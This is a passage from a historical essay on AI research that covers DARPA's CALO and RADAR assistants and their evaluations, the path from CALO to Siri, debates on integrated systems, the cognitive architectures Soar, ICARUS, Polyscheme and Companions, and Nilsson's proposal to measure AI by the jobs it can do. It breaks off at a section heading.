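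DARPA wanted the research to help soldiers. Brachman and Lemnios chose assistants as the first application. They imagined an executive assistant that got to know its user over the years and a "commander's associate" that would anticipate a battlefield commander's needs and relieve him of paperwork. Brachman told a DARPA conference in March 2004 that existing computers were "creatures of ignorance", according to Nextgov's *DARPA aims for machine cognition* (2004). David Gunning, who managed the assistant programme, later told AFCEA, a military communications association, that his teams were starting to apply the work to the Army's command-post software, a Navy network and the Air Force's daily mission orders.

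*DARPA's Digital Flunkies* (2003) reported that some defence analysts found it hard to see the military value of a program that schedules meetings and answers routine e-mail. But the office was a good place to start because the researchers worked in one, so they could use the software every day and find its faults, which they could not have done with software for a battlefield.

### The programme and its two projects

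In July 2003 DARPA awarded the first contracts (DARPA, 2003) for the Perceptive Assistant that Learns, later renamed the Personalized Assistant that Learns (PAL). SRI, the California institute where Nilsson had worked on Shakey, received $22 million for the first phase of a five-year contract. It shared the work with twenty other institutions, including MIT, Stanford and Boeing. SRI named its project CALO, after a Latin word for a soldier's servant. The letters stood for Cognitive Agent that Learns and Observes, and "Observes" later became "Organizes". Carnegie Mellon University received $7 million for the first phase of RADAR, short for Reflective Agents with Distributed Adaptive Reasoning. SRI later took over leadership of RADAR.

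SRI International's *Artificial intelligence* puts the whole programme at $150 million over five years, with more than 300 researchers. Adam Cheyer, CALO's chief architect, counted more than 400 on CALO. PAL was the flagship of a larger effort: the Department of Defense budgeted about $150 million for cognitive computing in fiscal year 2005 alone and planned to double that annual spending by 2011. SRI and its partners had about as much time as Minsky had wanted for his machine, but several hundred people rather than five.

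DARPA already knew that joining the parts would be difficult. In the 1980s it had paid for the Pilot's Associate, which was supposed to advise a fighter pilot by combining five expert systems. Lockheed's engineers made sure that the five could exchange data, but each pursued its own strategy, and the pilot got conflicting advice the first time they ran together. The engineers then gave all five a common chart of the pilot's goals and plans to work from. Brachman, Gunning and Burke conclude that a general system has to reconcile what its parts believe and intend, and that connecting their inputs and outputs does not do this. CALO had many more parts, and most of them were supposed to change their beliefs daily.

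### A meeting in CALO

The published chart of CALO's components lists about forty, grouped under managers for information, tasks, meetings and knowledge. In an invented example of how they were meant to work together, Ruth runs a project and her colleague Tom e-mails her to ask for an hour next week to go over the budget. One e-mail component estimates how urgent his message is and another extracts the request. The knowledge manager has to identify Tom as the T. Okafor in last month's minutes and link him to the budget project.

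The scheduler offers Ruth several meeting times, and she chooses Tuesday morning over Friday afternoon. A component for learning preferences can treat this as weak evidence that she dislikes late meetings, and after a few more such choices it should stop offering her Fridays. Ruth then reserves a room through a company web form that CALO has never seen. CALO could learn such a procedure from a demonstration or from instructions she gave in a dialogue, and then repeat it for the next meeting.

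Before the meeting, CALO gathers the relevant documents and messages for Ruth and can draft some slides. During the meeting, it transcribes speech, recognises handwriting and tries to detect when people have agreed on something. If Tom promises to send new figures by Thursday and Ruth accepts, the promise should appear in her follow-up list.

CALO therefore had to learn Ruth's preferences, her procedures, the topics she worked on and the people around her. Its designers had already built in the knowledge that offices have meetings and that a meeting needs a time and a place. The learners could also contradict each other. If the e-mail suggested that Tom was on the project and the meeting transcript suggested that he had left it, a "probabilistic consistency engine" was supposed to weigh the evidence and settle on one answer. The chart also has a box for "self-aware" learning about CALO's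 own learning, and others for transferring knowledge between tasks and between one person's CALO and another's. The chart doesn't show how well any of this worked, but Cheyer says that he and some other members of the project used the full system every day.

### How DARPA tested CALO

DARPA required CALO to pass a test every year for the work to continue. The test compared the whole system's performance before and after a week in which it learned from use. A single demonstration would not have separated the knowledge CALO had acquired from the knowledge its engineers had given it. If the same software did better after the week, the engineers' work could not explain the improvement.

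A measure of this kind rewards a system for starting badly, since a program that already knows how its user likes to work has less to gain from a week with her. A team that expects to be judged by the gain therefore has a reason to leave out useful knowledge it could easily supply. The score also does not show whether the assistant was worth having at the end of the week. Brachman, Gunning and Burke, two of whom had run the office and the programme, admit that preparing for the tests was often frustrating and "sometimes counterproductive", although they say the strain also led to new insights. They describe how DARPA measured CALO's learning but give no scores, so their account does not show how much CALO learned.

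### The disrupted conference

RADAR's evaluators published results from an experiment that compared people using the assistant with people doing the same difficult job without it (Steinfeld, Bennett and colleagues, 2006, *The RADAR Test Methodology*). Each participant took over planning a fictional four-day academic conference from an organiser who had fallen ill. The conference had just lost most of its rooms for a day and a half, and more than 130 talks and posters were already scheduled. The participant had two hours to move events, order equipment and catering, correct the conference website and write a report for the chair.

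Most of the information was in an inbox of 107 messages, 42 of them irrelevant. The team had hired English majors to write the messages, with spelling mistakes and annoying personalities. In one, a speaker says he has opera tickets for his wedding anniversary on Wednesday and wants the whole day free. In another, the organiser's niece asks whether he can get cheap tickets to *The Phantom of the Opera* for her parents' anniversary. The two messages use many of the same words, but only the speaker's affects the schedule.

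RADAR read the messages, sorted them by type of task, and helped with each task. If a hotel wrote that one of its rooms had changed, RADAR could open the form for that room and fill in the new values. The user would then correct any mistakes and submit the form. RADAR also had a program that looked for the best schedule, and it did better the more information it had about the rooms.

Steinfeld and colleagues compared three groups: people with ordinary office software, people with RADAR as programmed, and people with a RADAR that had also learned from earlier use. They counted it as learning if RADAR identified the size of one room as relevant, asked its user for it and stored the answer, but not if somebody copied the size of every room on campus into RADAR at once, which they considered programming. Both versions had the same programming, so the difference between them measured only what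 RADAR had learned in use. The group with ordinary software provided a check that CALO's before-and-after comparison lacked, because it would reveal whether RADAR without learning was worse than Outlook and a spreadsheet.

Outside evaluators designed the crisis and the scoring. Each participant received a score between 0 and 1. The schedule counted for two thirds of the score, and the website and report for a sixth each. Participants lost points for overspending or for asking too many people to give up their rooms. After exclusions, which included people who had fallen asleep and one who was deliberately disruptive, 95 participants remained. Participants using ordinary software averaged 0.507, those using the untrained RADAR 0.534 and those using the trained RADAR 0.633.

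So learning accounted for about 78 per cent of RADAR's advantage over ordinary software. Steinfeld and colleagues call all the differences significant, but chance would produce a gap as large as that between untrained RADAR and ordinary software nearly 9 per cent of the time, above the usual 5 per cent threshold for significance. The group with ordinary software also took the test in autumn 2005, while both RADAR groups took it the following spring. The evidence for the effect of learning is stronger, because the two RADAR groups were tested in the same season with nearly the same program, and chance would produce a gap as large as theirs less than once in ten thousand times.

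Most of the trained RADAR's benefit came from the schedule and from copying the schedule to the website. Only 28 per cent of the people who used it wrote a report for the chair, against 56 per cent of those with the untrained version, perhaps because they decided to spend their time on other tasks. Participants also found ordinary software easier to use than either version of RADAR, unsurprisingly, since RADAR was a research prototype and they had only half an hour's instruction. Ease of use therefore does not explain the higher scores.

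### Later versions and a human assistant

The team repeated the experiment with new sets of messages as RADAR improved. *RADAR* (Freed, Carbonell and colleagues, 2008) reports results from the project's second and third years and adds a fourth group, people who had ordinary software and a human assistant. The assistants were ten members of the research team, who shared the work and reminded the participants of urgent tasks.

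Faulring, Mohnkern and colleagues (2009) report the last large test, from August 2008, in *The Design and Evaluation of User Interfaces*. By then RADAR could also advise people on what to do next. It had learned this by recording experts as they worked through three other inboxes. An expert knows, for example, to enter all the room changes before computing a new schedule, because computing it twice wastes time and money. Beginners with RADAR saw a suggested order of work along the bottom of the screen and got a warning if they strayed too far from it.

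The table gives the mean scores from all these tests, with the number of participants in brackets.

| Test | Ordinary software | Ordinary software and a human assistant | RADAR without learning | RADAR with learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steinfeld and colleagues, year 2 | 0.507 (29) | – | 0.534 (34) | 0.633 (32) |
| Freed and colleagues, year 2 | 0.402 (18) | – | 0.509 (18) | 0.630 (18) |
| Freed and colleagues, year 3 | 0.409 (31) | 0.525 (20) | 0.534 (42) | 0.705 (32) |
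| Faulring and colleagues, August 2008 | – | – | 0.550 (23) | 0.754 (28) |

The two sets of figures for the second year do not agree. The team ran several tests that year, but Freed and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy, so the whole table should not be read as one series. Within their own figures, the benefit from learning rose 41 per cent, from 0.121 to 0.171, while the untrained RADAR hardly improved. The team was therefore improving the learning components, not just the office program around them.

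In the third year, people with the trained RADAR also did much better than people with a human assistant, but RADAR included a program for optimising schedules, while the human assistants had ordinary software. Even people with the untrained RADAR scored about as well as those with a human assistant. A fairer comparison would have given the human assistants the same optimiser.

In 2008, RADAR's advice on what to do next raised the average score from 0.706 to 0.754 and reduced the spread of scores by 44 per cent. It helped the weakest participants most, and the only very bad scores came from a few people who worked without it. RADAR had in effect collected the working habits of a few experts and passed them on to beginners, which the builders of expert systems had tried to do by interviewing people.

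### What the tests left out

The RADAR experiments are good evidence that a program can learn something useful on the job. They had control groups, outside evaluators and enough participants, and the effect appeared in every test. They also answer one complaint specialists made about plans for a whole mind, that nobody can score them. Steinfeld and colleagues scored a system with many different parts on a job that needed most of them.

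But the score measured a person and a program working together, and the person supplied the common sense. In the last test the messages contained 102 tasks, counting tasks of the same kind in one message as a single task. RADAR correctly identified 47 of them and suggested six that were not there. The team had made it cautious because they thought beginners would waste time on false suggestions. The participants had to find the other 55 tasks themselves. They also had to approve anything that other people would see, because RADAR's designers did not let it send a message or change the website on its own. This was sensible design, but it meant that the experiment could not show how RADAR would have handled an inbox without a person to correct it.

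The tests were even weaker as a measure of general intelligence, because they never gave RADAR a kind of task that its programmers had not expected. Its e-mail classifier chose among eight types of task that the programmers had defined beforehand. The evaluators kept the details of each crisis secret, but they had agreed its limits with the team in advance, partly so that the test would exercise the learning methods RADAR had. So even a crisis that surprised the participants gave RADAR only a new example of a familiar problem. Yet DARPA had asked for systems that could "respond intelligently to situations never encountered before", something Minsky had found specialised programs could not do.

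To test for that, the evaluators could have let RADAR learn from conferences for a month and then put it to work on a hospital's staff rota, without any new programming. Steinfeld and colleagues thought that most of its methods would carry over to other fields. Engineers built one of them, RADAR's message classifier, into the Navy's maintenance system for the F/A-18 fighter, where it sorted more than 6,500 fault reports by type and urgency well enough for the Navy to adopt it. This was a real return on DARPA's money, but narrow AI ordinarily spreads this way, with people fitting one component to a new job.

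DARPA's choice still had some merit, because a yearly test can measure progress only if it stays the same. But teams are tempted to prepare for a test that doesn't change. Gunning's teams were less free than most to settle for the tricks Kuipers had warned of at St. Thomas, because they had to show more learning each year, though always on the same job.

The Department of Defense also scaled back its official ambition. In its budget for fiscal year 2008, it still promised systems with "facilities for self-awareness" that "will know what they are doing." The next year's version of the same paragraph, in the department's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification Sheet* (2008), kept the ability to reason, learn and adapt but dropped both phrases.

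### From CALO to Siri

CALO's best-known descendant is Siri, the voice assistant on Apple's phones. While CALO was still running, Cheyer built lighter versions of it for people outside the project. One was CALO Express, for users of Microsoft Office. Another was Active Ontologies, a toolkit that let programmers describe a subject, such as restaurants, and connect the description to the services that act on it. In 2007 SRI set up a separate company to build an assistant for the new smartphones, using Active Ontologies as its base. Apple bought the company soon after its app appeared in 2010 and made Siri part of the iPhone in 2011.

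Siri therefore inherited a toolkit from CALO, along with its chief architect and several years' experience of what an assistant could usefully do. Even its name was apparently that of CALO's desktop program, IRIS, spelled backwards. Most of what users noticed was new. CALO worked on an office computer, among its user's files and e-mail, while Siri took spoken requests on a phone and passed them to commercial services that could book a table or find a film. Another company, Nuance, supplied its speech recognition. Siri could remember who its user's wife was, but it did not learn to help him better by observing his work, the ability DARPA had emphasized most.

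Brachman, Gunning and Burke write that PAL "produced" Siri, and Cheyer, in a note printed with their article, says that today's assistants would not exist without DARPA's support. All four were involved in the work. The evidence supports the narrower claim that DARPA paid for the team and the toolkit from which SRI made Siri. Amazon or Google might have built a talking assistant without DARPA's support, since dictation software already worked and both companies had strong commercial reasons to try.

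The same thing had happened to DARPA's previous assistant for commanders. Command Post of the Future began in the 1990s as a system that would reason, plan and understand speech and gestures. By the time the Army adopted it, the developers had removed the speech and the heavier knowledge-based parts, leaving an excellent way for officers to share maps and information. In both cases people wanted a light framework for connecting services or data, and the parts meant to make the system intelligent were not yet good enough to be worth including.

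### CALO's aims and the assistants of 2026

Office assistants now do nearly everything on CALO's chart. They can read an inbox and pick out what needs doing, propose meeting times, collect the papers for the meeting, draft the slides, transcribe the discussion and list who promised what. A user can also give them a type of job nobody defined beforehand, such as the hospital rota, by explaining it in a few sentences. This is the largest difference from RADAR and is close to what DARPA meant in 2002 by coping with the unforeseen.

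Present-day assistants work differently from what Brachman's office expected. CALO needed separate components to extract requests, recognise people and detect agreements, and an engine to reconcile their results. In a present-day assistant, a single language model does all of this and calls on a calendar or search program when needed. Developers still have to connect the assistant to workplace software, but they no longer have to get a dozen learning components to identify the same person consistently.

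Assistants still learn on the job, though the method has changed more than the purpose. Today's assistants usually adapt to Ruth by keeping notes about her, including that she avoids Friday afternoons, and reading them before proposing a time. The underlying model generally stays the same until its maker replaces it. DARPA's yearly test of CALO counted only the improvement over a week. A current assistant might do poorly on that test because it has most of its competence on the first day, yet still be far more useful to Ruth than CALO was.

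RADAR's scores cannot be compared directly with a current assistant's, because they measure how beginners and the program performed together on one invented conference. But the team made much of its material available to other researchers, and the obvious experiment is to give a current assistant the same inbox without a human user. It would have to find the 55 tasks that RADAR missed and decide which of the two messages about the opera should change the schedule.

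## The AAAI symposium of 2004 and the case for integrated systems

While hundreds of researchers were trying to join CALO's components into one assistant, others argued that the whole field should be building integrated systems, which combine several abilities, such as language, planning and learning. AAAI held eight small symposia in Arlington, Virginia, from 22 to 24 October 2004, including "Achieving Human-Level Intelligence through Integrated Systems and Research". The chairs of that symposium were Patrick Winston, a former student of Minsky's who had run MIT's AI laboratory for twenty-five years, and Nicholas Cassimatis, who had finished his doctorate at MIT two years before.

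They later edited a special issue of AAAI's *AI Magazine* on the same theme (Vol. 27, No. 2, 2006) with Erik Mueller, who researched common sense at IBM. Its seven articles covered topics from brain circuits to the control of robot vehicles. Most of the contributors were building whole systems of some kind, but they disagreed a good deal about what should unify the parts of such a system.

One project at the symposium illustrates what researchers hoped to gain from integrated systems. *Toward Virtual Humans* (Swartout, Gratch and colleagues, 2004) describes a training simulation for the US Army. The trainee plays a lieutenant who arrives in a village where one of his unit's vehicles has injured a boy. He has to talk to a simulated sergeant and decide whether to stay and help or hurry on to another unit that needs him. If he asks the sergeant "What happened here?", there are many true answers,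 including that the lieutenant has just driven up. The team had given its characters a model of emotion to make them believable, but the program could also use it to work out that the sergeant should talk about the accident, since that was what upset him most. A group working only on language would have had little reason to build one.

### Brachman's argument

Brachman was president of AAAI until July 2005 and ran DARPA's computing office for much of that time. He used his presidential address to argue for reintegrating AI, and published it the next year. He also wrote a short essay for AI Magazine in 2005, "Getting Back to 'The Very Idea'". The title echoes that of a 1985 book by the philosopher John Haugeland, who took the very idea of AI to be a machine that literally has a mind.

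AI had been a unified field 25 years earlier, according to Brachman (2006), in *(AA)AI More than the Sum of Its Parts*, but many people now saw it as a loose set of specialities with little interest in each other. This was awkward for AAAI, whose general conference had to compete with the specialists' own meetings. Brachman thought that the damage to the science was much worse. His argument comes to this:

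1. Intelligent behaviour comes from many abilities working together, none of which is intelligent by itself.
2. How these abilities affect one another is a research problem in its own right, and nobody can solve it by studying each ability separately.
3. A field divided into specialities has no place for work on that problem.
4. So a divided field will not reach human-level AI, however good the separate parts become.

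There is good evidence that people's abilities work together closely. In 1995 the psychologist Michael Tanenhaus and his colleagues tracked people's eyes as they heard instructions such as "Put the apple on the towel in the box." When only one apple was in view, listeners often glanced at an empty towel nearby because they briefly thought the apple was supposed to go there. They rarely made this mistake when there were two apples, because "on the towel" then told them which apple to pick up. What people saw was already affecting how they understood the grammar before the sentence ended. A program that parses the whole sentence before it uses its camera input cannot do this.

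Good parts also do not automatically work well together, as DARPA had learned from the Pilot's Associate. Cassimatis explained why this is hard to fix. Engineers usually put each method in its own module and let the modules exchange messages, but a message carries only a finished result. Suppose a robot's motion planner is searching through thousands of possible movements, and another module has evidence that a door is probably locked. That evidence should steer the planner away from every route through the door during the search. But the two programs store their knowledge in different forms and work in different orders, so it is difficult to let one influence the other's intermediate steps.

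Brachman's claim that a divided field leaves no place for such work is weaker, and he hedged it himself. Robot builders had never been able to avoid integration, and by 2004 people involved in the RoboCup robot soccer competition counted it among the biggest problems left in their field. In October 2005, five driverless vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course in a race organised by DARPA, which required them to combine vision, mapping, planning and control. *Integrated AI Systems*, a later history in AI Magazine, presents this race and the PAL programme as DARPA's return to the problem of integration after several decades of more divided research. Specialists evidently could work together when somebody funded a task that required it. Brachman would not have disagreed, since he had started PAL and pointed to large projects as a reason for optimism.

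The larger difficulty is that the conclusion follows only if each speciality's methods stay within that speciality. In 2005 this was a natural assumption, because speech recognisers, parsers and planners had almost nothing in common. But if one speciality finds a method that can also learn the other abilities, the field can get a broadly capable machine without anyone setting out to join the parts. This is roughly what happened with language models, which descend from the word-prediction methods of Jelinek's speech group. Brachman was right that the abilities have to affect one another, but in a language model they do so inside a single network, in ways learned through training rather than designed by an architect.

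### Whether anyone can score integration

Daniel Bobrow, whose algebra program Minsky had admired, shared Brachman's view of what the field should do next. Bobrow (2005), in *AAAI*, wrote that the most important challenge facing AI was to get components built by different methods to interact in larger systems. But specialists could object that such a system is much harder to score than a parser. When an integrated system fails, the fault may lie in any of its parts or in the connections between them, and the total score gives little help in finding it. Integrated systems are also hard to compare, because two of them may not attempt the same task.

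Some advocates of integration blamed the scores. Pat Langley, who wrote one of the articles in the special issue, organised another AAAI symposium in 2011 to revive the field's original goals. According to EIS's *Report on the AAAI Fall Symposium on Advances in Cognitive Systems* (2011), a blog post from a research group at Santa Cruz, he complained there that quantitative measures reward incremental work. His complaint was reasonable, but without scores researchers would have had to go back to judging programs by their demonstrations.

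A better reply is to score the whole system on a whole task. Researchers at Northwestern University led by Kenneth Forbus used tests that people already took. *Solving Everyday Physical Reasoning Problems by Analogy using Sketches*, by Klenk, Forbus and colleagues, takes its problems from the Bennett Mechanical Comprehension Test, which employers use to choose technicians. Test-takers look at drawings of everyday situations and answer questions such as which of two wheelbarrows would be easier to lift. The test also covers electricity, heat and sound, and it was not designed to be easy for computers. Still, a high score is weaker evidence of general ability in a program than in a job applicant.

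Researchers can also measure integration directly. When AAAI set up a conference track for such work in 2007, it asked that papers "demonstrate the synergy achieved" by joining components. Suppose a system's planner can solve 40 of 100 problems alone and its language component can solve 30, including 15 that the planner also solves. Separately, they cover 55. If the joined system solves 75, the additional 20 are problems that neither component could solve alone, and other researchers can try to beat that number. The RADAR team had made a similar comparison by testing the same assistant with and without what the assistant had learned.

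In *How to Put the Pieces of AI Together Again*, Sloman (2006) wanted the field to agree on tests before methods. He thought AI had split into factions partly because researchers misunderstood their failures. When a bold prediction did not come true, they blamed their tools and took up new ones, and each change left behind another group that knew little about the others. He proposed describing in detail some things a future machine should be able to do, as in his earlier ladder scenarios, and working backwards to the abilities it would need first. People who disagreed about neural networks and logic could still agree that a given milestone was worth reaching.

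In July 2007, about 35 researchers tried to draw up such an agenda at a two-day workshop near Boston, funded by the National Science Foundation. The summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, starts its list of human-level abilities with adapting and surviving for a long time in a rich physical and social environment, and learning throughout. No group could have tested that every year, let alone every hour. Researchers could score an integrated system, even if specialists thought otherwise, but doing so was slow and expensive, as with RADAR.

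### One decision in Soar

Many advocates of integration hoped to combine the parts of their systems through a cognitive architecture, a fixed design for memory, reasoning, learning and action that is meant to serve many tasks. Langley and colleagues (2009) compare it to a building's architecture, and the knowledge, which changes with the task, to the furniture. Designers differ over how much to build into the architecture. In October 2004, Rolfe and Haugh's *Integrated Cognition* surveyed the existing architectures for DARPA. One of the best known was Soar, which Allen Newell and his students John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom had begun in the early 1980s.

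Soar keeps its long-term knowledge as if-then rules and its description of the current situation in a working memory. Its rules mostly propose possible steps, called operators, and give reasons for preferring one to another, whereas an expert system's rules lead to conclusions. The architecture then chooses an operator, carries it out and starts again. Each round is called a decision cycle.

Suppose a red, a blue and a green block are on a table, and Soar has to stack them with red on blue and blue on green. It can move one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of that block. At the start of the cycle, Soar compares all its rules with working memory at once. One rule proposes any move that would achieve part of the goal, so Soar has two candidate moves, putting red on blue or putting blue on green. If it had a rule that favoured one of them, it would make that move and the cycle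 would end.

It has no such rule. This is called an impasse, in this case a tie, and Soar treats every impasse as a new problem to solve. It sets up a separate workspace in which the goal is to break the tie, and runs the same decision cycle there. It first simulates putting red on blue, but it would then have to take red off again to move blue. Next it simulates putting blue on green, after which red can go straight on top. So it creates a preference for moving blue first. Soar returns this preference to the original problem, which breaks the tie, and moves the blue block. In the next cycle, the only useful move left completes the stack.

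Soar also learns from the impasse. It traces which facts the preference depended on and turns them into the conditions of a new rule, a process called chunking. The colours made no difference, so the rule omits them. Roughly, the new rule is that if the goal is to have one block on a second and the second on a third, and both moves are possible, Soar should move the second block first. The next time Soar has to stack three blocks, whatever their colour, the rule applies and there is no impasse.

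This is elegant because one mechanism produces planning, noticing one's own ignorance and learning from practice. Soar needs to recognise only a few very general kinds of trouble, such as having several options with no way to choose or having no options at all, whereas Minsky's critics were supposed to recognise many particular kinds, and somebody had to supply each of them.

But Soar could already have derived everything in the new rule, since it needed knowledge of how blocks behave to simulate moving them. Chunking makes a system faster at using its knowledge but does much less to extend it. Soar's most impressive application of the 1990s was as a pilot. In a large military exercise in 1997, Soar programs flew hundreds of simulated combat missions with little human help. Even with a general architecture, they could do this only because programmers had written more than 5,000 rules about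 flying and air combat.

### ICARUS

Langley's contribution to the special issue presented ICARUS, an architecture he designed for agents in a physical world. ICARUS gives priority to acting and reasons about what to do only when it has no action ready, whereas Soar worked best when it could pause to reason.

Langley's program has separate memories for concepts, which are ways of recognising a situation, and skills, which are ways of bringing one about. Both form hierarchies. His main example was a simulated car driving through a city. The program infers from the positions of the painted lines that the car is in a lane, and then from the car's speed and direction that it is driving properly in the right-hand lane. It then takes a goal it has not yet achieved, such as being on another street, and finds a skill for achieving it. That skill consists of simpler ones, and the program follows them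 down until it reaches something it can do immediately, such as turning the wheel. It repeats this process on every cycle, so if another car pulls out halfway through a turn, it can react before finishing the turn.

When ICARUS has no skill it can use, it reasons backwards. For example, it may know how to turn right but be in the wrong lane. It then makes being in the correct lane a goal, looks for a skill that would achieve this, and stores the successful combination as a new skill under the name of the original goal. This new skill is a longer procedure that ICARUS can use as part of still longer ones, whereas Soar would have learned a rule for choosing between moves.

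The driving program showed that one design could recognise situations, act, solve problems and learn during a single task. However, the simulation made the task much easier by supplying lines, buildings and other cars as ready-made objects with known distances and angles. The teams in DARPA's desert race, by contrast, spent much of their effort on locating the road.

### Cassimatis's cognitive substrate

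Cassimatis started from the number of things a mind seems to need. Someone using a program that answers questions about football fixtures might ask for the first Steelers game after Thanksgiving, the World Series, the next full moon or his daughter's birthday. Even this small subject can draw on knowledge of holidays, baseball, astronomy and the user's family. Each kind of problem may also have its own best method. Rolfe and Haugh reported that many cognitive scientists expected a human-level machine to need hundreds of distinct subsystems.

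Cassimatis thought that human-level AI might need only a few mechanisms. Human brains evolved long before there were airplanes, parliaments or stock markets, so people must think about these with mechanisms that evolved for something else, presumably for dealing with objects and with one another. Language shows traces of this in its use of the same verb for movement and for other kinds of change. People say that a meeting *went* from two until four, that a house *went* to the eldest son and that a man *went* from sober to drunk. Cassimatis guessed that a machine would have most of what it needs if it could reason as well as people do about time, space, parts and wholes, categories, causes, uncertainty, beliefs and desires. He called this core a cognitive substrate and thought that adapting it to everything else would be relatively easy.

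His program Polyscheme was an attempt to build one. It consists of specialists, each of which uses its own method, such as a neural network, a set of rules or a map. Every specialist must be able to perform the same few operations, including drawing conclusions from a fact, suggesting what else it would help to know, and working out what would follow if something were true. At every step, all the specialists evaluate the same statement. For example, the map, the camera and the rules are all used to assess whether the door is open before the program moves on. Polyscheme searches for a route by evaluating a series of such statements, so input from the camera can interrupt the search at any point. Cassimatis and his colleagues used Polyscheme on a robot, which could revise a plan while still making it when the camera detected a change.

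Cassimatis parsed English with a model of how infants reason about physical objects, to show that the substrate could serve more than one subject. If a vase has fallen off a shelf, something must have pushed it. If there are claw marks on the shelf, a cat was up there at some time, and one has to decide whether the cat's walk and the push were the same event. In "John saw the man with the telescope", one similarly has to decide whether "with the telescope" belongs to the seeing or to the man. Cassimatis treated words as events that happen in an order and combine into larger events, so the physical reasoner could work out the structure of a sentence without any new algorithms.

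This is the most surprising result in the special issue and one of the least tested. Cassimatis worked through the structure of example sentences but gave no score on ordinary text, although the Penn Treebank had been available for over ten years. He reported that the parser took little extra work once he had found the parallels between grammar and physics. Finding them was surely the hard part, and a person did it. A machine that has to learn about football or parliaments would need to find such parallels itself. Cassimatis expected research on analogy to provide most of the solution.

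### Forbus and Hinrichs's Companions

Forbus and Thomas Hinrichs had made analogy central to their architecture, Companions. In their theory, people compare two situations by matching the relations in them, and pay less attention to what the objects look like. When enough relations match, people carry over whatever else they know about the familiar case to the new one.

A physics textbook might work through an example in which a stone falls from a bridge for two seconds. The solution ignores air resistance and multiplies half the acceleration of gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared, by the square of the time, which gives 19.6 metres. Given a problem about a parcel that falls from a crane for three seconds, a Companion would retrieve the stone example and match the stone with the parcel and the bridge with the crane. It would then reuse both the equation and the decision to ignore air resistance,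 and get 44.1 metres. Reusing the decision is more interesting than reusing the equation, because the laws of physics don't include a rule for when a student may ignore air resistance.

A program could pass a test of this kind by copying the solution and changing the numbers. Klenk and Forbus (2007), in *Cognitive Modeling of Analogy Events in Physics Problem Solving From Examples*, therefore had the Educational Testing Service, which administers many American examinations, evaluate the system independently. Its staff took problems like those in the Advanced Placement physics exam for secondary schools and varied them systematically to see how far the system could extend what it had learned. For example, they might change only the numbers, or give the distance and ask for the time. This was a much more demanding test than anything the special issue reported for ICARUS or Polyscheme. It did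 not test reading, though, because the system received its problems as formal statements in a vocabulary derived from Cyc.

Forbus wanted Companions to do more than pass examinations. In *Companion Cognitive Systems*, Forbus, Klenk and Hinrichs start from the observation that naturally intelligent systems are organisms, which most designers of artificial ones had overlooked. An organism has to look after itself and keep learning for years, while researchers usually restart a program for each experiment. Nine years later, in *Analogy and Qualitative Representations in the Companion Cognitive Architecture*, Forbus and Hinrichs (2017) were still developing the system and had extended their ideas from physics to social matters such as degrees of blame. A Companion can reason that more of one thing means more of another without exact figures for either, so it can reason about blame in the same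 way as water pressure.

### Integration becomes a speciality

AAAI's 2007 conference had a track on "Integrated Intelligence", chaired by Langley and the roboticist Reid Simmons, which accepted anything from a combination of two components to a complete robot. The society later ran a similar track called *Integrated Intelligent Capabilities*. Brachman had hoped that integration would bring the specialities back together, but it became another speciality, with its own reviewers and papers. Langley and others eventually started a separate conference, Advances in Cognitive Systems, which was still meeting in 2025.

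### Modules around language models

The idea of an architecture became central to AI again in 2023, when programmers began to turn language models into agents. A language model by itself produces text and then stops, so programmers put it in a loop to make it carry out a long job. At each step, the surrounding program gives the model the goal and the results so far, and the model chooses an action, such as searching a memory or running a piece of code. This is close to Soar's decision cycle, with the model in place of Soar's rules. Some builders of these agents recognised the resemblance. In 2023 Theodore Sumers, Shunyu Yao and two colleagues at Princeton published a general scheme for language agents that took its types of memory and its decision cycle largely from Soar.

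There was good evidence at first that the modules helped. In 2023 Joon Sung Park and colleagues at Stanford and Google filled a simulated town with 25 characters, all run by the same language model. Each character had a memory of what it had seen, a process that drew general conclusions from those memories, and a planner for its day. As the researchers removed these parts one after another, human judges found the characters' answers about their lives less and less believable.

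Programming agents show how such benefits can shrink as models improve. In 2024 a Princeton group gave GPT-4 Turbo special commands for reading and editing files, and tested it on 300 real faults in open-source software. The agent repaired 18 per cent of them, compared with 11 per cent when it had only the ordinary command line. In 2025 members of the same group built an agent with about 100 lines of code and only the command line. With a newer model, it repaired 65 per cent of the faults in a related set. The two sets differ, so the scores are not directly comparable, but the new agent performed well without the special commands that had raised the earlier score by more than half.

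A better model has less need for structure that makes up for its weaknesses, such as the special commands that compensated for clumsiness with ordinary tools, or a planner for a model that loses track of its goal. But modules that supply information and abilities from outside the model become more useful as the model gets better at using them. These include access to a calendar, a means of running code, and a memory of last week's meetings, since no model can deduce what somebody said there, however intelligent it is.

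The question is less settled in robotics. Large learned models have done so well there that by 2025 some researchers were complaining that the variety of approaches was shrinking rapidly. They pointed out that a robot must make decisions at several levels at once, from planning the whole job to choosing the next hand movement, and wanted colleagues to keep exploring architectures that represent those levels explicitly.

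## Nilsson's 2005 proposal to measure AI by the jobs it can do

Advocates of integrated systems tested their programs in various ways, but they had no common measure of how far the field was from human-level AI. Nilsson proposed one in 2005, the fraction of paid human jobs that machines could do acceptably. The proposal grew out of an argument he had begun ten years earlier, when he urged the field to return to its original goal.

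### "Eye on the Prize"

Early AI researchers wanted programs that could solve problems of every kind. Nilsson's *Eye on the Prize* (1995) described how the emphasis had moved to "performance programs", such as MYCIN for diagnosing blood infections, which are highly competent in one area and of little use outside it. He thought the field was about to return to programs with general, humanlike competence. He wanted to keep the specialised programs because a general program could use them as tools. Similarly, an accountant need not multiply seven-figure numbers in her head, as long as she knows when to use a calculator, what to enter and whether the answer is plausible.

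Nilsson called a system of this kind "habile", an old word for skilful. Nilsson (2010) defines habile systems as ones that could learn to use smart tools, as people do. Most of the difficulty lies in the learning. A program written to consult MYCIN about infections is only a larger performance program. A habile system would find out for itself what MYCIN is good for, and might also learn not to trust its advice on whether a man needs amniocentesis.

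The turn towards human-level AI did not come when Nilsson expected. In *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, the slides for a Stanford lecture, Nilsson (2008) listed 22 technical tools that AI had developed and noted that little work was being done towards human-level AI. Another slide, which he credited to a question from Peter Hart, a colleague from the Shakey project, charts AI's progress by the age of the person a program could match. The ages fall from a 40-year-old diagnostician around 1970 to a hot-rod driver of about 20 in 2005, and then to a 10-year-old child at a date marked only with question marks. Minsky had made much the same joke about backwards evolution.

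Nilsson's idea about tools has held up better than his timing. A language model can now multiply two large numbers by writing and running a line of code, and it can often learn to use an unfamiliar program by reading the documentation.

### What the employment test requires

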